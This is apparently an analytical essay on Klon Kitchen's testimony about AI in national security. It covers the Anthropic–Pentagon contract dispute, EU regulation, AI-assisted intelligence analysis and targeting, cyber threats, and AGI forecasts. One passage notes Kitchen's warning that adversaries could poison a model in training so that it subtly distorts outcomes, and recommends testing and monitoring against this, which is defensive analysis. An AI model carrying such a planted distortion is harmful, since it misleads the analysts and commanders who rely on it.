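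Kitchen said much less about what should happen when a leading company and the Pentagon disagree, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, its terms for the Pentagon had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

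In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

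Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Quartz (2026), both laws were meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company.

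The government's case rests on who commands the armed forces. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

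Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The company viewed a ban reaching well beyond the Pentagon's own contracts as punishment for its opinions.

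The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She noted that officials had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential just before they declared it dangerous, and that they kept negotiating with it afterward. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but affirmed that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers.

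Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and considered it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

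On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

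Kitchen is not known to have commented on the dispute. His earlier writing does not settle which side he would take, but it helps separate two questions that the dispute has conflated. One is whether the Pentagon can avoid depending on a single company. It can by controlling the interfaces, as in the Army's approach. GenAI.mil takes a similar approach and still offers three other models after losing Claude. An official told Vincent that the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock".

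The other problem is who decides how the military uses a product that a company still owns. Wright (2026), in *Beware the Rise of the ‘Pentagon-Silicon Complex’*, raised the same problem about Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, which own the technology they build for the military. Kitchen approved of leaving intellectual property with suppliers as a way to attract them, but he did not discuss what else they might want to control.

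The contract's history also bears on "managed, not solved". The Pentagon used Claude for well over a year under Anthropic's two prohibitions, which did not delay that use. The prohibitions became an obstacle only when the Pentagon made their removal a condition of expanding its use of Claude.

### Allies and European regulation

Kitchen wanted the same closeness between government and industry to extend to America's allies, but he thought Europe was making that harder. He told Gallagher that "military interoperability is going to be predicated on regulatory interoperability." If the rules differ too much, a company that supplies several allies may leave one market or offer a different product there.

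His main example was the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. In his written statement, Kitchen called it overly prescriptive and said the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies. He cited a letter in which more than 150 European companies warned that innovative firms might move abroad. He also objected to European plans to keep data within the EU, which he thought would disrupt exchanges that allies need. At the hearing, he said the EU seemed to have concluded that to build its own technology, it must constrain American technology and sometimes decouple from it.

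The Act has a large exemption that his statement does not mention. As adopted in 2024, it does not cover AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had already excluded purely military systems. A European army can therefore buy an American targeting system without the Act applying.

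Kitchen's argument can still hold, because the exemption covers only systems that are "exclusively" military. A system that a company sells to both armies and civilian customers remains subject to the Act, and most generative AI is of that kind. The costs he described could discourage developers from serving Europe at all, which would leave European forces with less to buy.

The strength of this effect depends on how much military products differ from commercial ones. They already differ somewhat. Anthropic made separate Claude models for national-security customers, and the ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is a version for the Pentagon. A developer could also make a separate version for a European defense ministry, but it would still have to follow the Act for whatever it sold to the public.

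Kitchen's position is also in tension with what he had written about the Army's robotic tanks. He praised a design in which components from different makers work together because the Army sets the interfaces. Allies could likewise agree on how their systems exchange data while each country regulates its own companies as it sees fit. Slotkin raised a more immediate problem at the hearing when she wondered whether even the Five Eyes, America's closest intelligence partners, had arrangements for sharing data outside a joint platform. Changing the AI Act would not create such arrangements.

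American rules could also divide the allies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observed that the fight over Claude could not have happened in the same way in Europe. If a European ministry adopted Claude while the Pentagon's designation stood, the two forces would be using different models because of an American decision. Kitchen reasonably argued that incompatible rules can hinder joint operations, but he gave no example of the AI Act doing so, and the Act's exemption makes its direct effect small.

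## What AI means for intelligence work

Kitchen's written statement ends with four long-term problems that AI creates for national security leaders. The first is volume, because AI can produce findings faster than people can verify and interpret them. The second is opacity. A system can reach a correct answer without giving reasons anyone can follow, which makes its biases hard to find. The third is authority. People tend to defer to a system that has performed well, though it can still make mistakes or be used in a situation that its training did not cover. The fourth is lethal autonomy. Kitchen wants lethal autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

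Volume, opacity and authority are problems for intelligence analysts, who draw conclusions from evidence, while lethal autonomy concerns weapons. The two subjects overlap when the armed forces use AI to find targets, because a mistaken analysis can then kill someone even if a person approved the strike.

### A warning drawn from intercepted messages

The statement describes the problems in general terms. In an invented example, an AI system reads 8,000 intercepted messages and reports, citing 12 of them, that a group is preparing to attack an American embassy within a week. An analyst has to decide what to tell the ambassador.

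American intelligence analysts work under published standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgments are, separate evidence from inference, and consider other explanations. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) applies such standards to AI. These standards show fairly precisely where the problems Kitchen describes would affect an analyst's work.

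The analyst can read the 12 cited messages in a few minutes, but reading all 8,000 at 30 seconds each would take about 67 hours. She can therefore check whether the cited messages support the warning, but she can't easily check what the system left out. If she reads 300 of the others at random and finds nothing that contradicts the warning, she can be about 95 percent sure that no more than 1 percent of them do. About 80 messages could still contradict it, and one of them might show that the "delivery" under discussion is an ordinary purchase, such as a refrigerator. The 12 cited messages may also all repeat one man's boast, in which case she has only one source, and the directive requires her to say how good it is.

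The opacity of AI systems makes it hard to separate evidence from inference. An AI summary of intercepted messages might state that a group has obtained explosives when the messages mention only "the materials". The analyst can ask the system for an explanation, but a language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, so the answer may not match how it reached the conclusion. She has to rebuild the argument herself from the original messages. If she can't, she should not present the claim about explosives as something the intercepts show.

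The system's estimate of probability raises a similar difficulty. Directive 203 ties words to numbers, so that "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent. It also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI-supported analysis state calibrated probabilities instead of words, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. This would help with questions that come up often. But attacks on embassies are rare, so the analyst would have few past cases to check the system's numbers against.

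Authority is the hardest of the three problems, because most alarms from even a very good system can be false. Suppose 1 in 100 batches of messages precedes an attack, and the system raises an alarm for 90 percent of those batches and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 batches, it would flag 9 of the 10 that precede an attack and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of those 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be real, so even after an alarm, an attack would be "very unlikely" in the directive's vocabulary.

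Yet a 15 percent chance is 15 times the usual risk. That is enough to justify extra guards at the embassy, but not nearly enough to justify an air strike on the house where the messages originated. Whether to act on the machine's conclusion depends on how accurate it has been and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Looking for a rule

Kitchen says in his testimony that people must work out when they can rely on AI and when their own judgment should come first. He asks for checks and limits but gives no rule for deciding. Mahmoudian comes closer to one with the principle that human oversight should increase with the danger. In lethal cases, AI would only supply information and patterns that people may have missed, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

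Kitchen is more specific in his essay for executives, where he warns that an adversary could corrupt a system during training so that it "could subtly distort outcomes" without anyone noticing until an important decision had gone wrong. He wants companies to test models against attack and to monitor them for odd behavior once they are in use. An intelligence agency would want both precautions, since its adversaries have good reason to deceive it. But the precautions are designed to catch tampering, and would not show the analyst when to overrule a system that has not been tampered with but has misread a conversation.

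A 2021 newsletter on government access to consumer data suggests that Kitchen prefers oversight to cutting off access. Its summary in The Dispatch's archive reads, "sequestering the government won't help, but oversight will." His testimony likewise favors letting agencies use the technology under supervision. His Washington Examiner piece does not return to the four problems. *Part Klon, Part Machine*, a 2023 podcast episode with Goldberg and Kitchen, covers AI more broadly. According to its description, Kitchen predicts an outcome somewhere between an apocalypse and a brave new world.

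Kitchen was once the lead analyst on al Qaeda's senior leadership, a job that presumably involved many uncertain warnings. His testimony includes no examples from that job, which is a pity, because someone who has had to decide whether to believe an intercept could say which checks analysts have time to make.

### What the agencies report

US agencies started with fairly modest uses of AI. According to the Belfer Center, by 2024 the FBI was using it to sort tips from the public, and the CIA's open-source branch had built a chatbot to help analysts search public material.

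The CIA's plans have since grown. In January 2026, ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, reported on a public discussion with two CIA officials, Larry Taxson and Israel Soong. Taxson described an analyst who arrives in the morning to find that AI has already sorted the night's intelligence by importance. Soong, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, wanted AI agents to identify what the agency doesn't know and propose ways to collect it. Both uses make the volume of material easier to handle, but they also let a machine influence what analysts see, and analysts can't dispute the system's judgment of a report they never receive.

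By April, senior CIA leaders had announced that the agency would build AI assistants into its analysts' platforms. The assistants will help sort data, draft judgments and test conclusions, according to QOSHE's *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis* (2026), a repost of a blog by William Keenan. The agency has run hundreds of AI projects and produced at least one intelligence product with AI's help. Testing conclusions fits the directive's demand for alternative explanations well. Drafting judgments is riskier because an analyst who starts from a fluent draft may edit the prose instead of questioning the conclusion.

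Soong said the main barriers were culture and talent, and that the agency had to work out which parts of a task need human judgment. The CIA is setting up a governance board and a plan for managing AI risks, and it intends to keep people involved at the most critical points. This resembles what Kitchen asked for, but the officials did not say publicly which points are critical or how often the assistants are wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agency has solved the problem of authority or only assigned it to a board.

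Keenan accepts that AI helps with tactical work but argues that it will never improve strategic judgment, because institutions already favor what they can measure. The concern about measurement is reasonable, but "never" is much harder to defend, since an assistant that finds the weak step in an argument could also help with a strategic question.

Other specialists think human spies will remain necessary. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, argues this in *Espionage in Our AI Future* and notes that the agency was already worried about Soviet work on artificial intelligence in 1964. For the embassy warning, a person with access to the group might learn in one conversation what remains unclear from 8,000 messages. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, are more ambitious about what AI could do for spycraft, but they acknowledge that their ideas depend on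 AI becoming substantially better at combining different kinds of data.

### Targets in the Iran campaign

The military has gone further with AI than the CIA has publicly said it plans to. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) give this figure in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and count 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

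This did not meet Kitchen's definition of lethal autonomy, because military doctrine requires people to identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and review the legality of the strike before a commander approves it. The danger lies in the problem of authority. Intelligence officials have said they want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If one reviewer spent ten minutes on each decision, that pace would require about 167 reviewers working at once without a break. With fewer reviewers, either the pace would have to slow or each decision would get less scrutiny.

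Accuracy matters more at that speed, but the public evidence on it is old. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those results can't be used to calculate how many strikes on Iran hit the wrong target, because recognizing objects is only an early step and the software may have improved in the two years since. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

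They also cite reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10 percent of the identifications were wrong, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. Israel's military disputes parts of this account. If the reporting is accurate, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, and such short reviews could have caught few of them.

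The evidence so far suggests that outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than a single AI error, led to a strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. A better model might not have helped if it had used the same old records. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, which is as relevant to targeting as to written reports.

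Kane and Chaudhry's proposal is closer to a rule than anything in Kitchen's testimony. Independent testers would compare each new version of a model with human analysts on classified data and measure how carefully operators check its recommendations at wartime speed. No model could be used for targeting until tests had shown how its accuracy compares with analysts'. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on the dangers of AI, but the proposal should also appeal to people who want faster adoption, since commanders are more likely to use a system they have reason to trust.

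Kitchen's advice that such problems be "managed, not solved" works only if somebody measures them, and the Pentagon is poorly placed to do so. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half. Congress later authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a body to oversee AI, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

### Disinformation and automated cyberattack

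Kitchen considered the four problems long-term. The dangers he put first in 2023 were a flood of disinformation and the "exponential growth" of cyberattacks.

Kitchen predicted that almost anyone would be able to make convincing fake media, tailor it to individual people and use it to weaken trust in elections. The prediction about making fake media has clearly come true. The effect on trust is much harder to establish, because Americans' confidence in their institutions had been falling for years before generative AI, and people who watch a fake video may already have believed its message. The PLA's procurement documents mention deepfake tools, a sign of foreign interest.

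False information can also reach voters when no hostile government is involved. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterms. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Kitchen's account of the threat focused on malicious actors and left out errors from products that people consult in good faith.

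Kitchen told Kim that AI would let far more people create and automate malicious code. Gains in software development, he said, would help "the bad guys" as much as anyone else. Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Kitchen said the war in Ukraine had held it back because Russia had put many of the criminal groups to work on its own attacks. He expected ransomware attacks to surge once the war slowed, and generative AI to make the surge worse.

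By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has hardly changed, but the number they exploit has roughly doubled because there are more flaws in total. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 for the 2025 total. One doubling doesn't establish the exponential growth Kitchen predicted, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure how many attacks succeed or how much damage they do.

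Much of the surge also comes from people looking for flaws to fix. Kitchen recommended using AI to detect threats and automate the response to attacks, but he did not discuss defenders using it to find flaws before attackers do, or what would happen if they found more than they could fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Attackers with similar tools can look for the same flaws until maintainers write fixes and users install them.

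### Artificial general intelligence

At the hearing, Khanna said that Elon Musk had told him and Gallagher that artificial general intelligence was five or six years away. The term usually means AI that is about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Wang called it poorly defined and a distraction from the systems that already existed. Kitchen agreed. He expected models to become steadily more capable and to show abilities that nobody had trained them for, but he called the five-year timeline "aspirational", according to the House Armed Services Committee. Mahmoudian used the same word.

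Five years after the hearing is July 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than most definitions of general intelligence. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that another group, Sentinel, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

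Such forecasts can be wrong, and the groups are not all predicting the same thing, which supports Wang's complaint about the definition. Still, a timeline that Kitchen dismissed in 2023 is now close to what some serious forecasters expect. If they are right, analysts will soon have to decide when to overrule a system whose judgment is usually better than theirs. In his statement, Kitchen treated this as a long-term problem.
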